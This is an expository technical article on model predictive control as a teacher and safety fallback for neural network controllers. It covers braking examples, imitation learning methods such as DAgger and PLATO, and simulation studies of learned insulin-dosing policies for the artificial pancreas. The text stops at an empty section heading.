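# Model predictive control as teacher and fallback for neural network policies in insulin delivery and driving

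## What model predictive control does and why a network would copy it

Model predictive control (MPC) controls a machine or process using a mathematical model of it. At regular intervals, a computer simulates the effects of different sequences of actions over a short period ahead, selects the best one by a chosen measure that also respects a set of limits, and carries out its first action. It then repeats the calculation from the system's new state. Engineers use MPC in chemical plants, energy systems, robots and automated cars. *MPC-guided Imitation Learning of Neural Network Policies for the Artificial Pancreas* (Chen, Paoletti and colleagues, 2020) describes it as the main algorithm for the artificial pancreas, a system that reads the glucose level of a person with diabetes from a sensor and sets the dose of an insulin pump.

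Researchers in insulin delivery and driving have also trained neural networks (functions with many adjustable numbers, fitted to examples) to reproduce an MPC's decisions, mostly because a network is faster. But an MPC's safety comes from checks it makes at every step, and a network that only reproduces the results makes none of those checks. Some researchers keep the MPC to correct or replace the network when its output cannot be trusted.

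### The control loop

Write x for the state, the list of numbers that describes the system's condition at one moment, and u for the action. For a car that approaches an obstacle, the state could be the gap and the speed, and the action the braking. For a person with diabetes, the state includes the glucose in the blood, the insulin still at work and the food not yet absorbed, and the action is a dose. The model is a function f that predicts the next state from the present state and action:

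xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ)

Each round of the loop begins with the current state, x₀. Sensors rarely deliver all of it, so most controllers need state estimation, a separate calculation that infers the hidden part from noisy measurements. The optimiser then considers plans of n actions, where n steps is the horizon, and computes for each the cost

J = ℓ(x₀, u₀) + ℓ(x₁, u₁) + … + ℓ(xₙ₋₁, uₙ₋₁) + W(xₙ)

ℓ penalises each step for being away from the target or for using too much effort, and W, the terminal cost, stands in for everything that happens after the horizon. The constraints rule out plans with, for example, a negative insulin dose or a car inside an obstacle. The optimiser picks the remaining plan with the lowest total penalty. The controller applies only u₀, then measures again and computes a new plan, because the real system will move a little differently from the model. MPC therefore defines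 a policy, a rule that maps observations to actions, although nobody writes the rule down.

Sometimes no plan meets all the constraints, so the optimiser has nothing to return. *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Reiter, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025), explains the common remedy, which is to allow violations but penalise them heavily. If the penalty is steep enough and has the right form, the softened problem has the same solution as the strict one whenever the strict one has a solution. Otherwise, it yields the plan with the smallest violation. This keeps the controller running, but it cannot prevent a collision that no plan would avoid.

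### Recursive feasibility, terminal sets and stability

A car driving at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle can brake at 5 m/s². Stopping from speed v with deceleration a takes v²/(2a) metres, which here is 400/10 = 40 m. If the gap is smaller, no controller can avoid the obstacle. The car travels 2 m in each 0.1 s of delay, so if it had exactly 40 m and braked 0.1 s late, it would hit the obstacle at about 4.5 m/s.

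Suppose the car now has an MPC with 0.1 s steps, a one-second horizon, a cost that penalises any departure from 20 m/s, and one constraint, that the gap must stay above zero throughout the plan. At a gap of 50 m the best plan is to hold speed, since one second at 20 m/s ends 30 m short of the obstacle. The same plan is still best at 30 m. The constraint begins to affect the choice only when the gap falls to 20 m, and full braking from there ends in a collision at 14 m/s. Every plan up to that point met the constraint, but two steps later no plan can.

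This controller lacks recursive feasibility. Let Φ be the set of states from which at least one plan meets all the constraints. A controller is recursively feasible if its own actions never take the system out of that set:

x(t) ∈ Φ ⇒ x(t+1) ∈ Φ

Designers usually obtain the property by restricting where a plan may end. A terminal set Ω is a set of permitted states in which a simple known controller κ keeps the system safe indefinitely, because κ respects the limits on actions and never leads out of the set:

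x ∈ Ω ⇒ f(x, κ(x)) ∈ Ω

For the car, Ω can contain every state in which the gap is at least v²/10, and κ can be full braking. Under full braking, the stopping distance and the gap shrink at the same rate, so a car that starts in Ω stays there until it stops. If every plan has to end in Ω, the same one-second controller brakes in time, at a gap of 40 m or slightly more.

The general proof takes a few lines, and Hose, Köhler and colleagues (2023), in *Approximate non-linear model predictive control with safety-augmented neural networks*, use it as the basis of their method. Suppose that the controller has a plan u₀, …, uₙ₋₁ that meets the constraints and ends in Ω. It applies u₀. At the next step the remaining actions u₁, …, uₙ₋₁ are still valid, and they bring the system to a state in Ω, where one action of κ is also valid and leads to Ω again. The old remainder with this one action added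 is therefore a complete plan that meets all the constraints. It need not be a good plan. Its existence is enough to guarantee that the optimiser's problem has a solution at the next step, and by repetition at every later step. (The same leftover plan can serve as a fallback for a network, under the name of safe candidate plan.)

The tutorial *Implementation of Linear Model Predictive Control* (2021) points out that a small terminal set Ω shrinks the set of states from which the controller can start. If the car's plans had to end at a standstill, a one-second horizon would allow no plan from 20 m/s, since stopping takes four seconds. The horizon would need 40 steps instead of 10, and longer horizons take longer to optimise. A one-line formula gives the largest possible Ω for the braking car, but no such formula is available when the model includes steering, tyre grip and other traffic. *Receding-Constraint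 Model Predictive Control using a Learned Approximate Control-Invariant Set* (2023) describes suitable sets as extremely hard, perhaps impossible, to compute for nonlinear systems.

Recursive feasibility keeps the system within its limits but does not bring it to its target. For that the controller needs stability, which means roughly that a system near the target stays near it and settles there over time. The standard argument uses the cost J* of the best plan. If the terminal cost W falls under κ by at least the cost of each step, then along the controlled path

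J*(x(t+1)) ≤ J*(x(t)) − ℓ(x(t), u(t))

J* cannot drop below zero, so the step costs subtracted from it must have a finite sum and therefore shrink towards zero. Since ℓ is zero only at the target, the state approaches the target.

An MPC controller is recursively feasible and stable only if its designers built it to be. Reiter and colleagues report that designers often choose the terminal cost by rule of thumb and that many set it to zero. In their basic form, the guarantees also assume that there are no disturbances or modelling errors. If the road is wet and the car brakes at only 4 m/s², it needs 50 m to stop, and a controller that relied on 40 m will hit the obstacle at almost 9 m/s, even though its safety proof is valid for the braking it assumed. Robust MPC plans within tightened limits so that errors up to a stated size do no harm, but it still assumes that errors stay within that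 size.

### Reasons to replace the optimiser

The most common complaint about MPC is its computing time. De Baecke, Acerbo and colleagues (2026), in *An Integrated Architecture for Data-Efficient Real-Time Neural Imitation*, measured it for a Furuta pendulum, a rod that must be swung up and balanced by the motor-driven rotating arm it hangs from. Their MPC plans 60 steps of 0.03 s each. A new decision was due every 30 ms, but the MPC took 114 ms on average and 733 ms in the worst case. A network that imitates it took 4.8 ms on a laptop's processor (10.6 ms at worst) and 0.4 ms on its graphics chip. In the braking example, the car would travel 14.7 m during a 733 ms delay, more than a third of the stopping distance, and about 20 cm during a 10.6 ms delay.

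For safety, the worst-case computing time matters more than the average. A network performs the same operations for every input, so its computing time hardly varies. An optimiser for a nonlinear problem repeats its calculation until it converges, and Hose and colleagues note that it is difficult to certify in advance how long that may take.

The contrast is larger on small hardware. *The Mini Wheelbot* (2025) describes a small balancing robot whose MPC problem takes several hundred milliseconds to solve on a desktop computer. The network that replaced it learned from 3.5 million solved examples and runs on the robot itself in under 0.3 ms. In *Learning-based Approximate Model Predictive Control for an Impact Wrench Tool* (2025), the exact controller consistently missed a 1 ms deadline that the network met. The gain is sometimes smaller. *Enhanced Imitation Learning of Model Predictive Control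 through Importance Weighting* (2026) compares a network with a voltage controller that plans only two steps ahead, and reports 5.3 µs for the network and 7.2 µs for the controller. In that case, the better argument for the network is that it could imitate a finer version of the controller that is too slow to run in real time.

An older way to avoid online optimisation, for linear systems with quadratic costs, is to compute the whole control law beforehand as a table of regions with a simple formula in each. Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2026) explain in *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* that this does not scale, because in the worst case the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of constraints, which itself increases with the horizon. A network of fixed size avoids that growth but only approximates the control law.

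If an insulin controller doses every five minutes, even a 733 ms calculation causes no harmful delay, so the case for using a network instead of online optimisation must rest on the processor, memory and battery of a wearable device. Chen and colleagues argue that complex online optimisation is infeasible on such devices. That argument probably weakens as chips improve, or where a phone can do the work.

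Their other argument concerns state estimation. An MPC for insulin requires quantities that no sensor on the body measures, and errors in estimating them lead to errors in the dose. Because a simulator provides the full state, Chen and colleagues had the MPC compute doses from the true state of a simulated patient, and trained the network to produce the same doses from the measurements alone. Such an MPC is a privileged teacher, because it has information in training that the network will not have in use. The network then needs no separate estimator, but no network can distinguish two conditions of the body that produce the same recent measurements. In that case, its dose will be a compromise between the doses the teacher would have given for each condition.

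### Teaching and taking over

Reiter and colleagues classify combinations of MPC and learning partly by when the MPC is used. In one category, the MPC serves as an expert during training and is not used afterwards. In another, it is part of the deployed system. It can be a predictive safety filter, for example, which replaces a network's proposed action with the closest one from which a safe plan still exists. A designer may want both, using the same MPC or separate ones as teacher and fallback.

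Using an MPC only as a teacher protects the finished system much less than keeping it as a fallback. If the MPC is used only for training, the deployed network contains no model, constraints or terminal set. Hose and colleagues note that always applying the network's action does not guarantee that the constraints hold, even from states where the original MPC would have been safe. The network is also harder to adjust. An engineer who learns that a car's brakes have worn can change one number in an MPC, but De Baecke and colleagues point out that a network would need new training data and retraining.

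A fallback still takes the constraints into account, but it brings back at least some of the computation, and it has to act early enough. In the braking example, a fallback that takes over at a gap of 45 m can stop the car, but at 35 m even a perfect MPC would be too late.

### Imitation learning and distribution shift

Imitation learning trains a policy from a teacher's examples. In its simplest form, behaviour cloning, a programmer collects many states, has the teacher compute an action for each, and fits the network to minimise the average squared difference between its actions and the teacher's. This is ordinary curve fitting, and it counts differences of the same size equally, whatever their consequences.

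Fitting a network to an MPC's outputs can go wrong because nonlinear problems can have several good solutions, and the optimiser may return different ones in nearby states. If a car can pass an obstacle on the left or on the right, a network that minimises squared error on a mixture of both will tend towards the average, which is straight ahead. De Baecke and colleagues describe this averaging and reduce it by giving more weight to examples that reach the target sooner than their neighbours, but the problem remains when the alternatives are equally good.

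The network's training examples come from states that the teacher visited. Once the network is in control, small differences between its actions and the teacher's move the system into slightly different states, where the network has fewer training examples and is likely to err more. Machine-learning researchers call this mismatch between the situations in training and those met in use distribution shift. It is a particular problem for safety because a good teacher seldom enters dangerous states and so provides few examples of recovering from them.

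*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) showed the effect in a racing game whose track floats in space. A simple learner copied a human player's steering from images of the game. More laps of demonstration did not reduce the number of times the learner fell off, because the laps were all similar and did not show how to recover from a mistake. In a second game, Super Mario Bros., the teacher was a planning algorithm with full access to the game's internal state, which made it a privileged teacher. The planner always jumped well before an obstacle, but the learner that copied it often got stuck right against one.

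Their remedy is an algorithm called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. Run the teacher, record the states and its actions, and fit a first policy to them.
2. Run the learned policy and record the states that it reaches.
3. Have the teacher compute what it would have done in each of those states.
4. Add these examples to all the earlier ones, fit a new policy to the whole collection, and return to step 2.

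In the early rounds of DAgger, when the learner is poor, the teacher may take control for some of the steps. After the last round, the programmer keeps the policy that does best in a validation test. In the racing game, with one lap of data per round, DAgger produced a policy that no longer fell off the track after 15 rounds.

An MPC suits the role of DAgger's teacher because it can compute an action for any state in which its problem has a solution, including states that no sensible controller would reach. However, each answer requires a full optimisation. De Baecke and colleagues ran 1,441 rounds and collected almost 1.2 million examples for their pendulum. To save queries, they gave the network a second output that predicts the time left until the target. On a good path this prediction falls by one time step at every step, and the algorithm consults the MPC mainly where the prediction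 does not fall this way. The method matched plain DAgger in about a third of the time and with less than half the data. In 1,000 simulated starts, the finished network succeeded 95.7% of the time and the MPC 95.8%, but they did not always succeed from the same starts. In 4.3% of cases the MPC reached the target and the network did not.

### How fast mistakes add up

Ross and colleagues also compared the two ways of training mathematically. Let T be the number of decisions in a task (a different quantity from the planning horizon), and call it a mistake when the learner chooses another action than the teacher. Suppose that a plain copy makes mistakes at a rate of ε on states that the teacher visits. Then the expected number of mistakes over the task is at most

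T²ε

One factor T counts the steps at which a first mistake can occur. The other allows for the worst that may follow, which is that the learner is wrong at every remaining step. For DAgger, after enough rounds, the corresponding bound is

Tε′ + a constant

where ε′ is the error rate on states that the learners themselves visited in training.

An insulin controller that decides every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day. With an error rate of 0.001 in both formulas, the bound for plain copying is 288² × 0.001, or about 83 mistakes, and the growing part of the bound for DAgger is 288 × 0.001, or about 0.29. These are upper bounds under the formulas' assumptions, not forecasts. Ross and colleagues cite an example in which one wrong output makes the following ones wrong until a second error happens to reverse it. With the same numbers, their formula for this example gives about 35 mistakes,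 which is well below 83 but still more than a hundred times what the error rate on the training data would suggest. At an error rate of 1 in 288, the bound for plain copying reaches 288 mistakes, the total number of decisions, so it is no longer informative.

Comparing 83 with 0.29 also overstates DAgger's advantage somewhat. The two error rates refer to different states, and ε′ can be larger than ε because a network may fit the teacher less well on the untidy states that learners reach. The constant in DAgger's bound may by itself exceed 0.29. To bound harm rather than the number of mistakes, Tε′ must also be multiplied by the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. This factor is small where the teacher can recover within a few steps. At a gap of exactly 40 m, the braking car cannot recover. If it holds its speed for another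 0.1 s, a collision is certain, and no later example from the teacher can prevent it. Insulin poses a somewhat similar problem, since nobody can take back a dose once it is in the body.

Later work has narrowed the theoretical difference. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, prove that plain copying can also achieve linear growth in T if the teacher is deterministic and applies the same rule throughout, the learner's class of policies contains that rule, and training uses the logarithmic loss, which rewards a high probability for the teacher's action. They also show that DAgger-like methods cannot improve on this without additional assumptions. An MPC is usually deterministic, but a network is much less likely to be able to represent its control law exactly, and Foster and colleagues expect that consulting the teacher during training still helps in practice.

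These counts suit a choice among a few separate actions better than a dose or a steering angle. The learner will almost never match the teacher's dose or angle exactly, so the size of the difference matters. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) describes compounding errors as milder when actions are discrete, and *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) constructs continuous problems in which errors grow exponentially with the length of the task.

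### Monte Carlo dropout

Before a fallback can take over from a network, something has to indicate when the network is unreliable. Monte Carlo dropout can provide this signal with little computation. Dropout switches off a random selection of the network's units at each training step, and the Monte Carlo version continues to do so after training. The computer runs the network many times on the same input, with different units off each time, and uses the average output as the action and the spread of the outputs as a measure of uncertainty. De Baecke and colleagues, who tried it as a way to select training states, used 20 runs with a dropout probability of 30%. Chen and colleagues use it to make insulin doses more cautious. The spread is meant to reflect uncertainty from missing data, which shrinks as the training set includes more situations like the present one. More data does not remove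 uncertainty from noise. If a glucose sensor fluctuates by several mg/dL, the next reading remains unpredictable to that extent however many patients the network has trained on. De Baecke and colleagues warn that a dropout network can also be overconfident, with a narrow spread in states that it handles badly. The spread also doesn't measure how much an error in the action would matter. An uncertainty of half a metre per second squared in the braking is harmless at a gap of 200 m but may decide the outcome at 41 m.

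## Insulin policies learned in virtual patients

People with type 1 diabetes produce little or no insulin, the hormone that lets the body take up glucose from the blood, so an artificial pancreas has to supply it. The usual aim is to keep glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL, and researchers judge controllers mainly by time in range, the share of time glucose is within those limits.

Delays make this difficult. The sensor sits under the skin, and its readings are noisy and lag behind blood glucose. Insulin infused under the skin takes an hour or more to reach its full effect and keeps working for several hours, while a meal can raise glucose sooner. A controller that has given too much insulin can only stop and wait, and the patient may have to eat sugar. Too much insulin is also more dangerous than too little. High glucose damages blood vessels, kidneys and eyes, mostly over years, but low glucose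 can cause unconsciousness. Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter* that a severe episode can kill within six hours.

### A teacher that limits doses but not glucose

Chen and colleagues trained their network entirely on a virtual patient, a set of equations with 14 state variables that track glucose, insulin and food through the body. They presented the work at a control conference a year later, as *MPC-guided Imitation Learning of Bayesian Neural Network Policies for the Artificial Pancreas* (2021). The MPC that serves as teacher minimises

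J = d(G₁) + … + d(Gₙ) + β[(Δu₀)² + … + (Δuₘ₋₁)²]

G₁ to Gₙ are the predicted glucose levels over the next 150 minutes, and d penalises their distance from the target. Δu is the change in the insulin rate from one step to the next, and β sets how heavily abrupt changes are penalised. The plan can vary the insulin rate for the first 100 minutes. After that, it uses the basal rate, the steady background supply that a patient needs between meals.

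Apart from the model itself, the only constraint is that the insulin rate must stay within an admissible range. Glucose appears only in the cost function. The constraints therefore allow a plan in which glucose falls to 50 mg/dL, and the optimiser will choose that plan if it minimises the cost function. The controller has no terminal set and no terminal cost. It is recursively feasible only in the trivial sense that any sequence of admissible doses is a valid plan, whatever happens to the patient. A network that copied this MPC perfectly would inherit no guarantee on glucose, because the MPC provides none. It would respect the dose limits, but so would any network whose output is capped to the admissible range.

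The University of Virginia's MPC for insulin delivery, described in *Neural Networks for on-chip Model Predictive Control* (Castillo, Pryor and colleagues, 2025), also treats 70 mg/dL as a soft limit that a plan may cross at a penalty.

Chen and colleagues also gave their MPC the exact carbohydrate content of every meal in the next 150 minutes. They acknowledge this assumption, and they gave the same information to every controller they compared, including the network. All their results therefore assume a patient who correctly announces each meal's carbohydrate content 150 minutes in advance.

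### One MPC to label, another to steer

The training method adapts a robotics algorithm from *PLATO* (Kahn, Zhang and colleagues, 2016). DAgger lets the half-trained learner take control, which would make a real drone crash. Kahn and colleagues instead kept an MPC in control throughout training and gradually moved its choices closer to the learner's. The drone then visits states similar to those the learner would reach, but the MPC can still avoid a tree.

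For insulin, the loop runs as follows:

1. Start the virtual patient in a random condition and draw random meals for the day.
2. At each step, have the first MPC compute the best dose from the patient's true state. Store it as the correct answer for the current sensor reading, the previous dose and the upcoming meal information.
3. Have a second MPC compute a compromise dose by minimising J + ρD, where D is the average difference between its dose and the doses that the current learner would give.
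4. Give the patient the compromise dose and advance the simulation.
5. After 1,440 steps (the number of minutes in a day), retrain the network on all examples so far and begin a new round.

In round i, the weight ρ is 1 − 0.8ⁱ⁻¹. It is zero in the first round, when the learner is random, 0.2 in the second, 0.59 in the fifth and above 0.99 from the 22nd. Chen and colleagues ran 34 rounds of 1,440 examples each, for a total of 48,960. Every label comes from the first MPC, so the learner never trains on a compromise dose.

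The first MPC is a privileged teacher because it reads all 14 state variables from the simulator. The learner receives only the data a device would have, plus the future meals. The learner is an LSTM (long short-term memory network), which reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a memory forward. Networks without memory performed poorly, which makes sense because a single glucose reading does not show how much insulin is still active.

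Kahn and colleagues tested PLATO on a simulated quadrotor that flew through a winding canyon and a forest, guided by laser distances or a tiny camera image. During training it crashed less than once per two-minute round on average, about as rarely as under the unmodified MPC. DAgger crashed far more often once the learner had much of the control. They also proved a bound. Let T be the number of steps, ε the learner's training error, and δ the same factor as in DAgger's bound on harm, the most that one wrong action can add to the cost. The learner's expected cost then exceeds the teacher's by at most a constant plus an amount proportional to

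Tδ√ε

This is the same linear growth in T as for DAgger. The proof requires the steering MPC to stay very close to the learner, and even closer for longer tasks. Kahn and colleagues note that if δ grows with T, the method has no proven advantage over plain copying.

Chen and colleagues do not claim PLATO's bound for the insulin policy, and it does not carry over, because they measure the difference between the two doses in another way and their weight ρ never exceeds 1, however far apart the doses are. PLATO's other advantage, safe training, matters little here because a half-trained policy cannot hurt a virtual patient. The method would protect real patients from a half-trained policy, but the teacher needs their true state, which nobody could measure.

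The steering MPC made a large difference. After 20 rounds, the network trained with it kept glucose in range 79.60% of the time. A second network, trained for the same number of rounds on the same number of examples but with the first MPC steering, achieved 17.35%, or about four hours a day. The second network had the smaller error on its own training data, so distribution shift probably caused its failure. It was still improving, though much more slowly, so longer training would probably narrow the gap.

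### Choosing one dose out of 47

In use, Monte Carlo dropout produces 47 candidate doses for each decision, the smallest number for which a standard statistical inequality guarantees the accuracy that Chen and colleagues wanted. With at least 95% probability, any percentile read off the sample is within 20 percentage points of the true one. This is fairly loose, since the 9th lowest dose is at about the 19th percentile of the sample but its true percentile could be near the 39th. The guarantee also concerns only the network's own distribution of doses and does not show that any of them suits the patient.

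A simple controller would give the average of the 47. Chen and colleagues instead sort the doses from lowest to highest and use the latest glucose reading y to choose one. The published formula multiplies 47 by a fraction that has already been rounded up to a whole number. For any reading inside the range the rounded fraction is 1, so the formula would always select the highest dose, which contradicts the accompanying text. The form that matches the text rounds last:

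M = ⌈47 × (y − 70) / (180 − 70)⌉

where M is the rank of the chosen dose and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. At 90 mg/dL, 47 × 20/110 is 8.5, so the rule selects the 9th lowest dose. At 125 mg/dL, it selects the 24th, which is the median, and at 160 mg/dL the 39th. Readings outside the range would give impossible ranks, so the software presumably uses the lowest or highest dose there.

Suppose that the 47 doses are evenly spaced between 10 and 30 mU/min (thousandths of a unit of insulin per minute). At 90 mg/dL, the rule gives 13.5 mU/min. If the network becomes less certain and the doses spread out between 0 and 40 mU/min, with the same average, the dose falls to 7 mU/min. Uncertainty makes the policy more cautious when glucose is in the lower half of the range. At 160 mg/dL, the same change raises the dose from 26.5 to 33 mU/min.

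Chen and colleagues argue that the higher dose is safe because glucose is then well above the lower limit. But the dose acts mostly an hour or more later, when glucose may be much lower. A reading of 160 mg/dL could come from a patient whose glucose is rising after a meal or falling while a large dose is still active. The network receives the preceding readings and doses, so its candidates should be lower in the second case. The rule still selects the 39th candidate in both cases, and it adds the most insulin when the network is most uncertain about the right amount.

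Other work suggests that this is a real hazard. The University of Virginia's MPC is deliberately designed to do the opposite. It puts less weight on correcting high glucose as the insulin still active in the body increases, so that it can dose strongly at the start of a meal and hold back later. In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) simulated a controller that used fixed rules to correct learned policies. Its strong corrections for high glucose could push glucose too low. It then recommended food, and glucose swung back and forth.

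No such harm appeared in the tests by Chen and colleagues. In all three settings, patients spent less time below 70 mg/dL with the dosing rule than with the average of the 47 doses. The rule therefore seems to have been safe in those simulations, in which the controller knew every meal in advance, but a high current reading does not guarantee that it is safe.

### Results for five controllers

Chen and colleagues tested each controller on 90 simulated days in each of three settings. The first used the same virtual patient as in training. In the second, that patient's parameters varied over time, as they do in real people. The third used a different patient each day, from a cohort whose variation other researchers had estimated from clinical data. All controllers were tested on the same patients and meals. The table gives the percentage of time in range, with the percentage below 70 mg/dL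 in brackets. Glucose was too high for the rest of the time.

| Controller | Training patient | Same patient, varying | Patient cohort |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPC with the true state | 99.84 (0.00) | 99.80 (0.00) | 99.15 (0.00) |
| MPC with state estimation | 80.40 (0.92) | 79.88 (1.44) | 77.17 (0.85) |
| Network, dropout only in training | 85.40 (0.21) | 82.66 (0.53) | 82.63 (0.45) |
| Network, average of 47 doses | 86.33 (0.23) | 86.34 (0.33) | 85.45 (0.32) |
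| Network, dosing rule | 91.73 (0.13) | 91.73 (0.05) | 85.57 (0.04) |

(The paper's appendix swaps two nearly identical entries, the third row's result for the training patient and the fourth row's for the cohort. No conclusion depends on it.)

With the dosing rule, the network kept patients in range for 8 to 12 percentage points more of the day than MPC with state estimation did, or about two to three hours. It also reduced the time below 70 mg/dL, from about 13 minutes a day to 2 for the training patient. The rule outperformed averaging the doses by about 5 percentage points in the first two settings but had no advantage in the cohort.

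The first two rows show the value of knowing the patient's state. For the training patient, both MPCs had the correct model and the same knowledge of meals, and both delivered about 28 mU/min of insulin on average. The daily glucose peak averaged 181 mg/dL with the true state and 243 mg/dL with the estimated state. Since the amounts of insulin were the same, the difference in peaks must come from when it was delivered. The network delivered 29 mU/min, and its peaks averaged 217 mg/dL.

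The state estimator finds the single condition of the body that best explains the recent readings, and the MPC then plans as if that estimate were exact. The network instead compromises between the doses for all the conditions that fit the readings, which probably protects it from the worst errors. Kahn and colleagues found a related effect with their quadrotor. A network that used raw sensor readings flew much better than one that received the exact state and a local map of obstacles, because the second network's mapping was harder to learn.

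Because of the same compromise, the network performs much worse than its teacher, and more training on the same inputs would not change that. Chen and colleagues conclude that a direct policy is preferable to explicit state estimation whenever the true state is inaccessible. Their evidence supports this only for one estimator, on one model of the body with one kind of sensor noise. A better estimator could reduce or eliminate the direct policy's advantage.

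### How far the policy generalises

Chen and colleagues describe the policy as generalising readily to new patients, and a time in range above 85% in the cohort supports that, but the insulin doses suggest a weakness. MPC with the true state delivered 20.7 mU/min on average, and its dose varied considerably between patients. MPC with state estimation averaged a similar 20.6 mU/min, even though its model still had the training patient's parameters. The network delivered 28.6 mU/min with hardly any variation, almost exactly what it had given the training patient. It seems to have dosed everyone as if they were that patient, and most of the virtual patients tolerated it. With the network, the lowest glucose of the day averaged 87 mg/dL, against 116 for MPC with the true state. Despite the extra insulin, glucose was also too high for more of the time, 14.4% against 0.9%. Badly timed doses might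 explain part of that, but Chen and colleagues do not discuss it.

They also tested the policy on a different eating pattern, with meals about two hours later and larger, more frequent snacks. Time in range hardly changed, at 91.41%, 90.77% and 85.92% in the three settings, and they report that the policy generalised to the new meals. The results for low glucose were less reassuring. The average lowest glucose of the day fell from 82 to 77 mg/dL for the training patient and from 83 to 76 mg/dL for the varying patient, and both drops were highly significant. The varying patient's time below 70 mg/dL rose from under a minute a day to almost ten minutes. That is still a short time, but the change in eating pattern was mild and the policy knew the new meals in advance.

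The spread of the 47 doses can serve as a warning only if it widens in unfamiliar conditions. It widened very clearly in the cohort. For the varying patient it did not widen detectably (p = 0.25), but control was no worse either, so a wider spread may not have been warranted. We can't tell from the experiment whether the spread would widen if one patient's body changed enough to make the doses harmful, for instance during an illness.

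Even a clear warning would have limited effect, because this system has no fallback. The dosing rule always chooses one of the network's own 47 doses, and even the lowest could be too high. No MPC checks the chosen dose, and no level of uncertainty makes the system switch to another algorithm or stop the pump.

The network takes about 20 ms per decision on a workstation, including all 47 runs. This is more than 150 times faster than the MPC, which would therefore take about three seconds. Chen and colleagues expect the network to be similarly fast on a small device but do not report testing it on one.

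### Guarding a learned policy with forecasts

Several simulation studies from 2025 and 2026 add a check on each dose before the pump delivers it, which that policy lacks. Most of them apply this check to policies trained by reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error from a reward, without a teacher.

Huang and colleagues use a form of MPC as the guard. While the policy trains on a virtual patient, a second network learns to predict glucose from past readings and doses. The guard starts working once this network's error falls below 15 mg/dL. At each decision, it simulates 30 sequences of doses over the next 30 minutes, discards those that lead to unsafe glucose, and applies the first dose of the best remaining one. If all are unsafe, a safety controller scales down the policy's dose according to the time of night, the glucose level and its trend. Under their formula,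 a patient whose glucose is 80 mg/dL at 1 a.m., down from 90 at the previous reading, would receive about a third of the proposed dose.

Virtual adults spent 72.51% of the time in range, 2.54% more than with the baseline, with no increase in severe highs or lows. This figure is not comparable with the 91.73% reported by Chen and colleagues, because this controller received no information about meals. It is unclear how cautious the guard was, since the paper defines an unsafe prediction as below 70 or above 250 mg/dL in one place and as below 54 in others. A more basic limitation is that the simulation looks only 30 minutes ahead, when a dose has barely begun to act. It can therefore detect a fall in glucose already under way much better than one the new dose will cause. The teacher in the study by Chen and colleagues looked 150 minutes ahead.

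Huang and colleagues also describe an earlier design, HyCPAP, in which several learned policies vote and an MPC makes the decision when they disagree. This is closer to a true fallback, since disagreement is treated as a sign that the policies' output can't be trusted. They criticise another controller because its safety mechanism responds only to the current glucose reading and so cannot prevent a low. Their description matches the design in Zhao, Chaw and colleagues' *A safe-enhanced fully closed-loop artificial pancreas controller based on deep reinforcement learning* (2025), which combines "proactive guidance" during learning with "reactive correction" afterwards.

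Kwon and colleagues provide the most direct evidence of how policies perform on new patients. They trained policies with eight reinforcement-learning algorithms designed to respect safety limits, each on a single virtual patient per age group and type of diabetes, and tested them on nine others. Seven of the eight lost between 8 and 13 percentage points of time in range, typically from about 85% to 75%. The eighth reached only 37% on its training patient, which left little room for a further drop. The policy of Chen and colleagues lost 6 points when moved from its training patient to the cohort. Its imitation training may explain the smaller loss, but the announced meals or the different simulator could also explain it.

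Kwon and colleagues then added a shield, which forecasts glucose for the policy's most likely doses and penalises those that would take it below 80 mg/dL or too high. In type 1 diabetes, six of the eight policies gained 3 to 8 points of time in range and the other two gained nothing. An accompanying theorem states that if the forecast overestimates glucose by more than 10 mg/dL in at most a fraction α of cases, a dose that passes the check keeps glucose above 70 mg/dL over the forecast period with probability of at least 1 − α. The working version offers less protection than the theorem describes, because its penalties make a rejected dose unlikely but still possible. The forecast check is also turned off when glucose is between 60 and 80 mg/dL, to avoid overreacting to noise, so the policy acts alone in the range where a low begins.

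*Integrating Neural Differential Forecasting with Safe Reinforcement Learning for Blood Glucose Regulation* (2025) also filters a learned policy's doses through probabilistic forecasts and reports more stable glucose. All such guards depend on a learned model correctly predicting what a dose will do, which a small forecasting error does not establish. *Forecasting accuracy is not enough* explains that a network can predict glucose very accurately by continuing the recent trend, even if its forecasts barely respond to insulin. In data from two groups of real patients (13 and 12 people), the network without built-in physiology had the lowest one-step error. A guard whose model barely responds to insulin would forecast nearly the same glucose for a small dose and a dangerous one.

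*Tail-Risk-Aware Model Predictive Control for Hypoglycemia Mitigation in Automated Insulin Delivery* instead uses the network only to estimate the patient's state, and an MPC with explicit limits chooses the dose. This addresses the weakness in state estimation that lowered MPC's result by almost 20 points. The dosing rules can still be inspected, but the device must run the optimiser.

### Copying with far more data

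Castillo and colleagues trained a network to replace the MPC, but their training method was very different from that of Chen and colleagues. Their teacher works from an estimated state, as it would in a real device, rather than from privileged information, and the network receives the same estimate as input. The network therefore replaces only the optimiser, and any error in the estimate affects it as it would affect the MPC.

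They also used no steering MPC and relied on training data that covered a wide range of conditions. They ran the teacher on 100 virtual patients for a total of 12,328 simulated years, varying meals, exercise and insulin sensitivity, and collected about 1.3 billion examples. Most were near-duplicates from ordinary conditions, and a network trained on all of them would fit those conditions well and rare ones badly. So an algorithm kept an example only if it differed enough from every example already kept, counting differences in both state and dose. This left more examples where a small change in the patient's condition changes the dose a lot. Between 12 and 140 million examples remained, depending on the settings.

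Training on such filtered sets reduced the network's error about fourfold compared with training on the raw data. Towards the end of the filtering, at least three quarters of new examples were too similar to existing ones to keep. This suggests that the simulations had covered most of the conditions the simulator can produce under this MPC, but it is weaker evidence about conditions the simulator leaves out. Regulators have since cleared two of the resulting networks for testing in people.

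## Neural copies of an insulin controller tested in people

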